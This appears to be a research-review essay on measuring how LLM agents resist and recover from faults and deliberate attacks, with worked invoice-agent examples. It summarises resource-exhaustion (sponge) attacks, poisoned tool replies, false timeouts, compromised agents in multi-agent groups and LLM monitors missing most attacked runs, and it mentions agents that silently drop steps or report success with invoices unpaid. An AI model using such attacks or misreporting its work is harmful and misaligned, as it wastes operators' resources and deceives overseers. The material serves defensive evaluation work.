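*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) reuses the same formula, but with agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't update the comparison between people and language models. The researchers ranked recorded games by their resilience scores, inferred a reward from the ranking and used it to train new agents. Combining this reward with the usual individual one reduced the number of games in which the orchard collapsed. Using the score for training makes its timing flaw more serious, because if shocks come at different times, a game with a late shock can outrank one in which the agents responded better.

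## How is resilience to deliberate attack measured?

Testing an agent with random faults shows how it copes with accidents, but is a poor guide to how it copes with attacks. An attacker looks for the most harmful input, sends it repeatedly, and changes it once a defence starts to work. Suppose the invoice agent always misreads a layout used by one invoice in 1,000 and handles all others correctly, so its overall success rate is 99.9%. A fraudster who discovers the layout can use it on every forged invoice, and the agent's success rate on those invoices will be zero.

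Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. If a forged invoice has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, point out that defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs only one success. They describe malware detection as a cycle in which attackers alter their programs until the detector misses them, defenders retrain the detector, and attackers look for the next gap. A test with a fixed set of attacks covers only one round of this cycle. Since perfect prevention is impossible, Li and Zhu argue that defenders should aim for resilience.

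### Separate measures for vulnerability and resilience

Two common measures describe vulnerability to attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The amplification factor is the resources a task uses under attack divided by what the same task uses normally. Neither shows what happens to honest users during an attack or how the system recovers, so a test of resilience needs other measures.

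Suppose a fraudster starts sending forged invoices at 9 a.m. on Monday and sends 200 in all.

| Measure | What it describes | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Vulnerability | The agent pays 10 of the 200 forged invoices, or 5% |
| Amplification factor | Vulnerability | The model reads 117,000 tokens per forged invoice instead of 39,000, a factor of 3 |
| Service kept for legitimate users | Resilience | The agent processes 60 honest invoices an hour instead of 100, or 60% |
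| Time to contain | Resilience | The harness blocks the sender at 11 a.m., after two hours |
| Time to a verified clean state | Resilience | Staff finish checking the agent's memory and payments at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, after 56 hours |

The last two times differ because neither blocking the sender nor restarting the agent removes false notes, such as a fraudster's bank account number, from the agent's memory.

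A compromise is harder to contain when several agents work together. According to the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), the network's structure, routing rules and any shared memory determine how fast the compromise spreads. Undoing it is also much harder than in a single agent.

### Costs that a correct answer hides

Some attackers want to waste the victim's resources. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that an attack could multiply the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the smallest factor was about 66. These figures count only the tokens that the model writes, so the whole bill may grow by a different factor.

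Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, calculated costs from providers' listed prices. Their most expensive session under attack cost $3.40, 136 times the $0.025 maximum for an honest session. They also report an amplification factor of 14,293, but they define it differently, as a session's total input tokens divided by those of its first call. By that formula, an ordinary invoice has a factor of 9.75 without any attack, because the first call reads 4,000 of the 39,000 tokens. Dividing by the task's normal token use gives a factor of 1, so the figures of 658 and 14,293 can't be compared.

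Checking the final answer may not reveal this kind of attack. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, between 76% and 96% of the attacked queries both used far more resources and ended with the right answer. Without an attack, the models answered 84–100% of queries correctly. Language models monitoring the runs for suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked ones, probably because nothing in them looked harmful except their resource use.

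The attack instead increased energy use by roughly 100 to 560 times and slowed harmless work on the same machines to about half its normal speed. The slowdown measures how much service legitimate users keep, but it comes from a single server and a simulated agent, so a large provider might lose a smaller share. If the invoice agent suffered such an attack, its curve of correctly paid invoices could stay close to 100 while other customers waited and the company's bill rose sharply.

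### What a spending limit can do

The simplest defence is to cap the cost of each task. With a cap of five times the normal cost, an invoice that normally costs $0.05 to process can cost at most $0.25, even under an attack that would otherwise have raised the cost to $32.90. But some honest invoices need more than the cap allows. In the earlier example, an invoice that took four times as many model calls used more than nine times as many tokens, which would cost about $0.48. The cap would stop the processing partway through, and the company would spend $0.25 without getting the invoice paid.

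A cap on each task also doesn't limit the number of tasks. A thousand forged invoices that each reach the cap cost $250 instead of $50. The company can add a daily limit, but once the forged invoices have used it up, genuine ones have to wait too.

Zhou and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls limited the resources an attack could use but did not reliably stop the attack, which adapted to use as much of the allowance as it could. A typical attack then uses the full amount the cap allows.

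A spending limit can instead depend on progress. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 honest workflows. It completed 13 with a fixed cap of $0.10, and 22 when the control program released more money as the work advanced. The program interrupted no workflow early. This was a small test with one model, but it shows that a fixed cap can prevent an agent from finishing much of its honest work.

The same study compared ways of cutting the cost of rereading old tool results. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded on only 2 when the control program deleted those results, and on 10 or 11, depending on the provider, when it compressed them.

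Zhang and colleagues' safeguards contained all 41 recurring attacks under each of three settings. However, the test replayed recorded attacks, which could not adapt to new limits. A live attacker could be harder to stop, because one of the study's six attack types tries to stay just under any threshold it detects.

Few published tools seem to include such protection. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public projects that connect tools to agents and found visible safeguards in only 71, none of which had all four kinds they looked for. The program that runs the agent may still have its own limits.

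Another drawback of a strict cap is that the program must reserve enough before each call to cover the most expensive possible outcome. The default method in *Token Budgets* reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. A more exact count reduces the reserve to about the true cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

### SHIELD: a filter that learns from its misses

Another approach is to recognise an expensive request before the model starts work on it. Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, built a filter against sponge attacks, which are prompts that make a model do excessive computation. SHIELD puts each prompt through up to three checks and rejects it if it fails any of them:

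1. The filter compares the prompt's meaning with a database of known attacks and rejects it if the similarity is above 0.6.
2. It searches the prompt for known malicious fragments, which may sit inside a long and otherwise harmless text.
3. A language model judges whether the prompt is likely to exhaust resources.

If an attack gets through and the protected model produces an abnormally long output, SHIELD tries to repair its defences without retraining a model. An updating agent tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model, finds the part that causes the long output and adds it to the database. If the attack is of a new type, another agent also rewrites the instructions for the third check, tries several versions and keeps the best.

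The researchers tested the filter on four families of attack and on harmless questions from five public benchmarks. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are attacks with the share of attacks that the filter flags. The statistical filter checks for unusual sequences of words, and the model-based filter uses a language model to judge whether a prompt is an attack.

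| Attack family | Statistical filter | Model-based filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD's clearest advantage is on AutoDoS, whose prompts read like ordinary requests. The statistical filter scores within four points of SHIELD on the other three families and slightly higher than SHIELD on EOGen, although the paper describes SHIELD's scores as consistently the highest.

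The results don't show separately how often SHIELD rejects honest prompts, and a filter with a high F1 score in testing can still reject far more honest prompts than attacks in real use. Suppose a filter catches all 100 attacks in a test and wrongly rejects one of 100 honest prompts. Its F1 score is 99.5. In real use, only one prompt in 1,000 might be an attack. The same filter would then reject about ten honest prompts for every attack it stopped, and its F1 score would be about 17.

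Sivaroopan and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 so that the first check would not reject any harmless prompts in a validation set. That set had only 100 prompts in all, and the choice of threshold does not show how often the third check makes mistakes. The harmless prompts in the main test were also mostly short questions. A harmless request for a long report in many parts looks more like an AutoDoS prompt, so the error rate for such requests could be higher.

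Honest users also wait the longest. SHIELD's three checks take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. It can reject a familiar attack after the first, but an honest user's prompt has to pass all three, which takes about 1.8 seconds. Screening each of the invoice agent's six model calls would add more than ten seconds per invoice.

SHIELD's repairs are a form of recovery, but they begin only after an attack has succeeded. The main results show that detection improves after updates, but they do not give the time from a missed attack to a working repair. An attacker who kept inventing new prompts might get each one through once and also trigger the resource-intensive analysis that follows. Sivaroopan and colleagues did not test SHIELD against such an attacker, and they describe defending security models against adaptive attackers as an open problem.

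### When recovery helps the attacker

The methods that help an agent recover from accidents can also let an attacker consume more resources. In the earlier example, the invoice agent used 30,000 extra tokens when it started over after a failed database request. An attacker who can make the request fail at will might force ten restarts, bringing the total to 339,000 tokens, almost nine times the normal amount.

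*Token Budgets* warns that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anybody notices, even without an attacker. But an agent that never retries is also easy to attack, because one false error message can stop its work.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose a compromise, which is to allow recovery but pay for it from a fixed budget that nothing can refill. A control program called the host, which the agent cannot alter, divides each task into set steps. For an invoice, the steps might be to find the purchase order, get approval, pay and record the payment. The system then limits the agent in four ways:

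1. The host gives each step a token budget once, based on how much honest runs needed. Retrying, restarting or making a new plan does not renew it.
2. Before each model call, the host reserves the most that the call could cost. If the budget can't cover that amount, the call doesn't happen.
3. The host checks the business records before it accepts a step as complete. A tool can't unlock the next budget by sending back the word "completed".
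4. If a step runs out of tokens, gets stuck or meets a temporary fault, the host may allow recovery from a shared pool. In the experiments, the pool was 10% of the task's total token limit, and each task could have at most three recovery attempts.

Recovery starts from the last verified progress and leaves out suspect material. If it is unclear whether a payment went through, the host has to find out before the agent can try again.

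Suppose the invoice agent has a limit of 195,000 tokens, five times its normal use. The recovery pool is then 19,500 tokens, which covers one 10,000-token retry but not a second, and not a 30,000-token restart. An attacker who keeps causing failures can therefore waste at most 19,500 tokens on recovery. However, the agent may also leave a legitimate invoice unfinished if it runs into two separate database faults, even if a second retry would have worked.

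### Results with a fixed recovery budget

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer-service work for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. The baseline agent divided its work into the same steps but had no budgets or recovery pool. The attacks added junk text that stayed in the model's context, made tool replies much larger, or sent false timeout errors. The table gives results for the model Qwen3.8-Flash at the worst level of each attack.

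| Attack | Tokens per task, baseline | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Difference in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,000 | 180,000 | None |
| Lasting junk text | 275,000 | 213,000 | −14 points |
| Oversized tool replies | 913,000 | 211,000 | −3 points |
| False timeouts | 218,000 | 207,000 | +5 points |

The defence worked best against oversized replies, reducing the amplification factor from 5.1 to 1.2. It made much less difference against false timeouts, which had raised the baseline's token use by only about a fifth.

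The results for junk text show why vulnerability and resilience need separate measures. Bounded Autonomy reduced the amplification factor from 1.5 to 1.2, so the defended agent was less vulnerable to wasted tokens. But under attack it completed only 43% of tasks, compared with 57% for the baseline. Both completed 76% without an attack, so the defended agent kept 57% of its normal service and the baseline kept 75%. The defended agent also used slightly more tokens per completed task, about 495,000 compared with 482,000 for the baseline (average token use divided by the success rate).

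The recovery pool was essential to the design. Across all levels of attack, the defended agent completed these shares of its tasks:

| Attack | Without the recovery pool | With the recovery pool |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting junk text | 21% | 58% |
| Oversized tool replies | 23% | 64% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% |

Much of this gain probably comes from undoing interruptions that the defence caused. Under the junk-text attack, the baseline completed 57% of tasks at the worst level, whereas the defended agent without a recovery pool averaged 21% over all levels. The agents used between 19% and 39% of the pool's tokens, depending on the attack.

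The defence seems to interfere little with legitimate tasks when there is no attack. With the other model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, overall success was 86% with the defence and 83% without it. Success in individual fields rose or fell by several percentage points, but some samples were very small. For airlines, a five-point difference was one task out of 20.

All the attacks followed fixed scripts, so the results don't show how the system would fare against someone who studied it. An attacker who knew the limit of three recovery attempts could save some disruption until after the third. The token limit would still hold, but the task might never finish, which could be all the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues also assume that nobody has compromised the host or the records it checks. The host needs a prepared plan for each kind of task, which is more realistic for paying invoices than for open-ended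 research.

### Faulty and hostile members of a group

An attacker may also gain control of one agent in a group. The other agents normally trust its messages, so a false result can spread without anyone breaking into the rest of the system.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) is an early study of this problem, first posted in 2024. It tested six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with one faulty agent at a time. To make an agent faulty, the researchers either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

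| Structure | How the agents work together | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent compares answers from agents that also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | The agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchical structure, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors. Each structure also had only two systems. One linear system and one flat system did only programming, the task on which faulty agents reduced performance most, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. Some of the difference between structures may therefore come from the tasks.

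The damage also depends on the faulty agent's position. Huang and colleagues compared a faulty agent that gave instructions with one that carried them out in two systems, and the faulty instructor did more damage in both. In the main experiment, however, the faulty member of each hierarchical system was a worker, not the judge or critic that produced the final result. A hierarchy that copes well with a random faulty worker may still be vulnerable to an attacker who targets the agent at the top.

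Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by telling agents to challenge each other's work and by adding an inspector that corrected messages. In one linear system, a faulty agent had reduced programming accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0%. By the share-of-loss formula, they recovered (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3), or 96.4%, of the lost accuracy. The inspector was honest in this test, but an attacker who controlled it could alter every message in the group.

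Later work confirms that structure matters, but not for every task. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups of seven agents with one to six malicious members. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the groups maintained consensus in most structures even with six malicious members. On XSTest, a set of questions about safe and unsafe requests, results depended much more on the structure. The best scores were 94.3% for a star-shaped network with the malicious agents at its edges and 74.3% for a network that linked every agent to every other. Repeatedly exchanging messages also took a lot of computation, which an attacker could try to exploit.

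The design that best withstands random failures may not be the one that best withstands attacks. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes between reliable, faulty and adversarial agents. *ResMAS* (2026) studied random failures and found that groups were much more resilient than a single agent, and that their resilience increased with the number of agents and links. More links give honest agents more chances to correct a mistake, but a compromised agent can also use those links to spread mistakes. The *ResMAS* result therefore doesn't show that a densely connected group would withstand an attacker who chose which agent to take over.

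## What should a test of recovery report?

Two agents can complete nearly the same share of their tasks but differ widely in how much effort they spend recovering. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares ten designs of embodied agent, each controlling a simulated household robot. The 400 tasks involved finding, handling and carrying objects, and the researchers disturbed some runs by changing the surroundings, the objects or the wording of the instructions. Reflexion, which reviews its failures before trying again, completed 56.3% of its tasks, and CoPAL, which plans and corrects robot actions, completed 55.8%. On the study's measure of recovery cost, Reflexion scored 57.3 and CoPAL 11.9.

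### Recovery cost, stability and stress capacity

Recovery cost is the extra work an agent does between leaving its normal course and returning to acceptable progress. In simplified notation, the formula is

*C* = (1 / *W*) × Σ (*d*t / *n*t) × *g*t

The sum runs over every step of the recovery. *W* is the amount of normal work that remained when the trouble began, *d*t is the time step *t* took, *n*t is the normal time for such a step, and *g*t measures how far the agent's effort exceeded normal. This excess combines extra planning, extra movement and retries, and setbacks such as lost progress or added risk. Effort below normal counts as zero excess, so it cannot offset extra effort in other steps.

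Suppose a robot drops a cup with 12 units of work remaining and needs four steps to get back on course. Each step takes 1.5 times as long as usual, and *g* is 2 throughout. The result is 4 × 1.5 × 2 / 12 = 1. If the robot drops the cup with only 3 units remaining, the same four steps give a result of 4. A fair comparison of two agents therefore has to disturb both at the same point in the task.

Stability measures how much a small change in the conditions upsets a run:

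*β* = the largest value of |*L*(changed run) − *L*(original run)| / size of the change

*L* is high when a run's estimated chances of success jump suddenly. If a rewording of size 0.5 raises *L* from 0.30 to 0.45, the ratio of the change in *L* to the size of the rewording is 0.3. *β* is the largest ratio found, and a low *β* is good. Testing more changes can raise *β* but never lower it, so a laboratory that tries 1,000 rewordings may report a worse *β* than one that tries ten, even for the same agent.

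Stress capacity is the highest level of stress at which the agent still performs acceptably. The researchers set limits for five things: task progress, the number of required conditions met, recovery cost, stability and safety violations. At each stress level *λ*, from 0 to 1, they calculate how well a group of similar tasks meets each limit, as a ratio in which 1 or more is acceptable. The margin is then

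*M*(*λ*) = (average of the *K* lowest ratios) − 1

and the stress capacity *λ*\* is the highest level at which the margin is not negative. A system that fails at level 0.4 but passes at 0.6 would get a capacity of at least 0.6, so the whole curve is worth publishing.

The table gives results for seven of the ten designs. Lower values are better for recovery cost and *β*, and higher values are better for the other two columns.

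| Design | Tasks completed | Recovery cost | *β* | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| SayCan | 57.0% | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| Baseline system | 53.0% | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 |

No design led on every measure. SayCan completed the most tasks, ReAct had the lowest recovery cost, InnerMono was the most stable, and CoPAL had the highest stress capacity.

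The researchers then tried to improve one property at a time, and each change made something else worse. Giving the planner hints after a failure cut recovery cost from 59.11 to 33.73, but completion under stress fell from 0.887 to 0.819. To improve stability, they added a record of finished and unfinished subtasks, but this reduced *β* by only 0.24%, from 0.6788 to 0.6772, while completion under stress fell from 0.903 to 0.750. A monitor that interrupted unproductive waiting raised completion under stress from 0.833 to 0.917, but recovery cost rose from 36.70 to 99.59.

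The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The unmodified system's recovery cost was 59.11 in one comparison, 51.01 in another and 36.70 in the third. The comparisons may have used different tasks, but a difference of about 22 points with no change to the system is a reason for caution about an improvement of 25 points.

### Simulation, limits and the judge

All these results come from a simulator. Disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3, and the recovery cost rose with the severity of the stress, which is evidence that the study's measures work in the simulator. But a real robot can also break the cup or wear out its gripper, and the researchers list a comparison with physical robots as future work. They also checked three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found similar resilience profiles, but this is weak evidence about much larger models.

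Stress capacity also depends on limits that somebody has to choose. If an agent has a recovery cost of 25, the ratio of limit to cost is 0.8 with a limit of 20 and 1.2 with a limit of 30. Raising the limit can therefore increase an agent's stress capacity even if the agent hasn't changed. The paper doesn't state its limits, which are in an online code repository, so a reader of the paper alone can't judge how hard CoPAL's capacity of 0.85 was to achieve.

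In the study, a language model judge rates progress towards the goal, how sensible each action is, and efficiency. Its ratings help determine *L*, so they also affect *β* and, through *β*, the stress capacity. If the judge favours one style of planning, it could give some designs an unfair advantage on two of the three measures. Advani's judge models show that this risk is real, since they tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. When a task has a checkable result, such as a cup in the sink or a payment in an account, a program can confirm it directly. A judge is more useful for questions without a fixed answer, such as whether a detour was reasonable, and a sample of human ratings can show how often the judge is wrong.

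### "Resilience" without a shock

Some measures with "resilience" in their description don't test recovery. Lassiter and Bent's compendium defines resilience as the ability to "withstand, adapt to, and recover from disruptive events". It lists three measures for resilience and adaptation, all from *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025).

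The Chain Robustness Score is the percentage of tasks with at least three steps that an agent completes correctly. It requires no shock, so an agent can score 100% without encountering a fault. Some of an agent's success on long tasks may come from recovering from errors, but the score can't show how much. The best design in the paper scored 77%. On three-step tasks, an agent could get that score by performing each step correctly about 92% of the time and never correcting an error, or by performing each step correctly only 80% of the time and correcting 59% of its errors (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.59 ≈ 0.92).

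The Adaptability Delta is an agent's performance after it has seen a few examples minus its performance without them. An agent that improves from 60% to 85% scores 25 points, and one that improves from 90% to 95% scores 5. This measures learning from examples rather than recovery, because nothing disturbs the agent and it has no loss to recover from.

Multi-Step Task Resilience does include recovery:

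*MTR* = tasks in which the agent corrected its own error and succeeded / all multi-step tasks

Dividing the number of tasks in which an agent recovers by the total number of tasks can give a lower score to an agent that makes fewer errors and recovers from more of them. Suppose one agent makes errors in 40 of 100 tasks and recovers in 30 of those 40, while another makes errors in 10 of 100 and recovers in all 10. The first agent scores 30% and the second 10%. An agent that never made an error would score zero. Dividing by the number of tasks in which an error occurred gives the actual recovery rate, which is 75% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

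AlShikh and colleagues report scores of 23–29% on this measure for agents that completed 79–89% of their tasks. These scores could mean that the agents recovered poorly or that they made few errors. They don't describe real agents, because the researchers generated all the data from statistical distributions they had set.

You can identify most mislabelled measures of recovery by asking whether the score would change if the agent met the same fault and failed to recover. The Adaptability Delta wouldn't change, because its test contains no fault. The fault ratio would change, but it measures retained accuracy, not how long recovery takes or the resources it uses.

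### Runs that never recover

Recovery time is undefined for a run that never recovers, and many averages leave such runs out. For example, Or defines mean recovery time over completed pairs of faults and recoveries. The recovery cost of a simulated robot is likewise defined only if the robot got back on course. ReAct's low cost of 6.5 is hard to interpret without its success rate of 38.5%, since an agent that gives up early may also have a low cost.

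*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a ReAct agent takes 1 to 2.5 seconds to recover from a failed tool. Another design it compares never recovers from unanticipated combinations of failures. That design silently drops steps and runs to the end, so the paper calls its recovery time "effectively infinite". An average taken only over successful recoveries would leave those failures out.

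Suppose a company breaks the invoice agent's connection to its database in ten test runs and watches each run for 30 minutes. The agent recovers in 2 minutes in six of the runs and has still not recovered when the other four end.

The mean recovery time among the six runs that recovered is 2 minutes, but it would be the same if 600 other runs had failed. The median of all ten runs is also 2 minutes, because more than half of them recovered. The median, which Or suggests as an alternative, can therefore hide a large minority of runs that never recover.

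A capped mean includes every run by counting the unrecovered ones as 30 minutes:

(6 × 2 + 4 × 30) / 10 = 13.2 minutes

Statisticians call this a restricted mean. It is the average of min(*T*, *L*), where *T* is the recovery time and *L* is the time limit. It also equals the area, up to *L*, under a curve that shows the share of runs that have not yet recovered. Here, that share is 100% for the first 2 minutes and 40% for the remaining 28, so the area is 2 + 0.4 × 28 = 13.2 minutes.

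Researchers already use this method for related problems. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measures how long an agent keeps using a stored shortcut after a change has made it unreliable. It reports the restricted mean delay and the share of unreliable shortcuts still in use at the end. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how many steps an agent takes before it ends its run by making a claim, and uses the same method to handle agents that have not done so within 20 steps.

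The capped mean can reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival agent recovers in all ten runs but takes 10 minutes each time. It is five times slower than the first agent by the mean among recoveries, but faster by the capped mean, at 10 minutes against 13.2. A company that needs service back within 5 minutes would still prefer the first agent, which recovers in time in 60% of runs, while the rival never does. Publishing the share of runs recovered within 2, 5, 10 and 30 minutes would help both this company and buyers who can wait longer.

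The cap affects the result. If the company had watched for an hour and the same four runs had still not recovered, the capped mean would have been 25.2 minutes. The figure of 13.2 is therefore a minimum for the true mean, and two capped means are comparable only if they use the same cap.

Sometimes a test ends early for an unrelated reason. Suppose the testers' computer crashes after one minute in two of the four unrecovered runs, so nobody knows whether the agent would have recovered in those two. The Kaplan–Meier method, which both papers use, counts each run only while the testers were observing it. Eight runs were still under observation at the two-minute mark and six of them recovered, so the estimated recovery rate is 75%. The method fails if the testers stop runs because they look hopeless, since the remaining runs would then be unusually good.

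Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about the recovery rate. The observed rate is 60%, but an agent with a true rate of 40% or 80% could easily recover in six runs out of ten. The 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

|0.6 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 10)

Solving for *p* gives a range from about 31% to 83%. If 60 of 100 runs had recovered, the range would have been about 50% to 69%. The calculation assumes the runs are independent. A company would learn less from ten repetitions of one invoice than from ten different invoices.

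Finally, the four unrecovered runs may not be equally bad. An agent that stops and asks a clerk for help causes a delay, but one that reports success with half the invoices unpaid also hides the delay. A test should count the two outcomes separately.

### One score or several?

There is a reasonable case for combining the measures into a single score. A company choosing between agents will have to weigh the measures against each other, even if it never writes down the weights. Separate measures also let sellers advertise whichever result favors them. In the household study, the makers of ReAct, InnerMono and CoPAL could each pick a resilience measure on which their agent did best. With a combined score fixed in advance, only one of them could claim the best result.

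The difficulty in combining measures is choosing their weights. The household study's results can be combined by scaling each measure so that the best of the ten designs scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the others fall proportionally between them. CoPAL's recovery cost then becomes (57.3 − 11.9) / (57.3 − 6.5) = 0.89. The study itself does not combine its results, so the following scores are calculated from them using this method.

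| Weight on recovery cost | Weight on stability | Weight on stress capacity | Winner | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | Baseline system | 0.78 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | CoPAL | 0.79 |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | ReAct | 0.86 |
| 15% | 70% | 15% | InnerMono | 0.82 |

Four sets of weights produce four winners. One of them is ReAct, which completed fewer than four tasks in ten.

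The ranking can also depend on which other systems are in the comparison. With equal weights, the baseline system beats CoPAL by 0.78 to 0.76. Removing Reflexion lowers the worst recovery cost from 57.3 to 43.5. This changes the scale, so CoPAL wins by 0.75 to 0.73 even though neither system has changed. Fixed limits for the scale would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to justify them.

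AlShikh and colleagues don't prescribe weights for their eleven measures, because different uses may need different ones. But they propose, as future work, a single index with weights that could adjust to an organisation's priorities. Such an index might help within one company, but would be of little use for comparing results between companies, since each would use a different formula.

Averaging can also hide an unacceptable failure. The stress margin in the household study is based on the average of the *K* lowest ratios. Suppose *K* is 2 and those ratios are 0.8 for safety and 1.3 for recovery cost. Their average is 1.05, so the margin is positive and the system passes, even though its safety violations are 25% above the limit. The study averages several ratios to avoid the rigidity of relying on the lowest alone, but that rigidity is usually desirable for safety. The study also defines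 a stricter check for individual runs that uses only the lowest ratio, and this system would fail it.

Publishing a score gives developers a reason to tune their agents to the test. If the test always breaks the database connection for one minute, an agent that waits 61 seconds and tries again will do very well but be no better prepared for anything else. With a combined score, developers can work on whichever part is easiest to improve. They can tune their agents to separate measures too, but separate measures make it easier to see which part improved. Testers can reduce the problem by changing the faults for each round, keeping them secret until the round is over, and then publishing them so that others can check the work.

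Testers can also tune their analysis by trying many comparisons and publishing only the favorable ones. Xu guarded against this by specifying 44 comparisons for each of two computer platforms before injecting any faults, and by marking comparisons with missing results as incomplete. The plan was documented in the project's own dated records rather than an outside registry, but specifying comparisons in advance is still better than choosing them afterwards.

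A combined score is useful for a particular decision once the buyer has set minimum requirements. For example, a company might reject any agent that makes a duplicate payment, then rank the rest by total loss and cost. But the score leaves out too much to be a general measure of resilience, so a test should always report the separate results with it.

### The minimum report

The report should include enough information for another team to repeat the test and for a buyer to see what went wrong. Ten fields are enough for most purposes.

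The report should first identify the system, including any people who help it, and its function, which determines what counts as recovery. *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents* (Leaf, Adams and colleagues, 2023) points out that existing definitions of resilience emphasise keeping a system in a desirable state, while many agents have a goal to reach. An agent that pays 100 invoices an hour recovers by returning to that rate, while one that has to reconcile a year of accounts by Friday recovers if it still finishes correctly and on time.

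The report should also state what the shock was, how severe it was, and when it happened. A crash just after a payment request can do far more harm than one before it. Jarmak recommends stating the claim about recovery before stopping the agent, and describes tests that stop it at five stages of a job, from work it has not started to work it has safely recorded. Testing at several severities shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses.

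A test of recovery should report the depth of loss, which is how far performance fell below the baseline, and the total loss, which is how much output was lost over a fixed period. The baseline should come from matching runs without the shock. The period has to be the same for every agent, because changing it can change their ranking.

Detection time should have its own field because an agent can't repair a fault that neither it nor anyone else has noticed. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a 100-step task. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ending in failure. If the agent never corrects errors, about 10% of runs avoid failure. If it has a 25% chance at each step of detecting and correcting an existing error, about 60% do. These percentages are illustrative and don't measure how much detection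 matters for any particular agent.

A test should report recovery rate and recovery time together, along with the number of runs, the time limit and how it treated runs that did not recover. It should also report the extra tokens, tool calls and staff time used for recovery, including what the agent used on failed attempts, which may be most of the total.

Lasting damage is whatever remains wrong after service returns, such as duplicate payments or false notes in memory. The agent's own log is a poor record of this damage. Xu used a separate log of the target system, which showed that after crashes and repeated requests, each of three simpler harnesses had carried out the same action more than once in 117 of 200 trials. Xu also counted unresolved actions separately instead of assuming that they had succeeded or failed.

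The last field is the response to a second shock, since a system can be weaker after recovering from the first. Wang and colleagues cite results for an early coding agent based on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failure may have made the agent worse at editing, or the edits that failed may have been harder to begin with. A tester can separate these explanations by giving the same fault to agents that have worked equally long on the same task without an earlier shock. Timing should restart at the second shock, because including the calm period before it can inflate the score, as it did in the orchard experiments.

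For a deliberate attack, the report should add the attack success rate and the amplification factor, and keep both apart from the recovery results.

The table fills in the ten fields for the invoice agent. All the figures are invented. They extend the earlier example, in which six runs recovered in 2 minutes and four did not recover within 30 minutes.

| Field | Invented result for the invoice agent |
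|---|---|
| System and function | The model, its harness and the payment service, without a clerk; pay each valid invoice once, for the right amount |
| Shock and severity | The database drops all eight connections once, just after the agent sends a payment request; new connections work immediately |
| Baseline | Ten matching runs without the shock: 100 invoices an hour, no duplicate payments |
| Depth of loss | Output falls from 100 invoices an hour to zero in all ten runs |
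| Detection time | 20 seconds in six runs; no alarm within 30 minutes in the other four |
| Recovery rate and time | 6 of 10 runs recover (95% interval 31–83%), each in 2 minutes; the mean capped at 30 minutes is 13.2 |
| Total loss | An average of 22 invoices per run in the first 30 minutes |
| Recovery cost | 90,000 extra tokens in each run that recovers and 1.2 million in each run that doesn't, an average of 534,000 |
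| Lasting damage | One invoice for $1,310 paid twice, in one run; three other payments unresolved in the agent's records |
| Second shock | Ten minutes after recovery, the same fault hits the six recovered runs; four of them recover again |

The full report shows that this agent didn't recover in four of ten runs, a fact its seller could leave out while truthfully advertising that it "recovers in two minutes". Those were the same four runs in which no alarm went off, so the company should look first at detection. If every run recovered in two minutes, the average loss would fall from 22 invoices to about 3.3.

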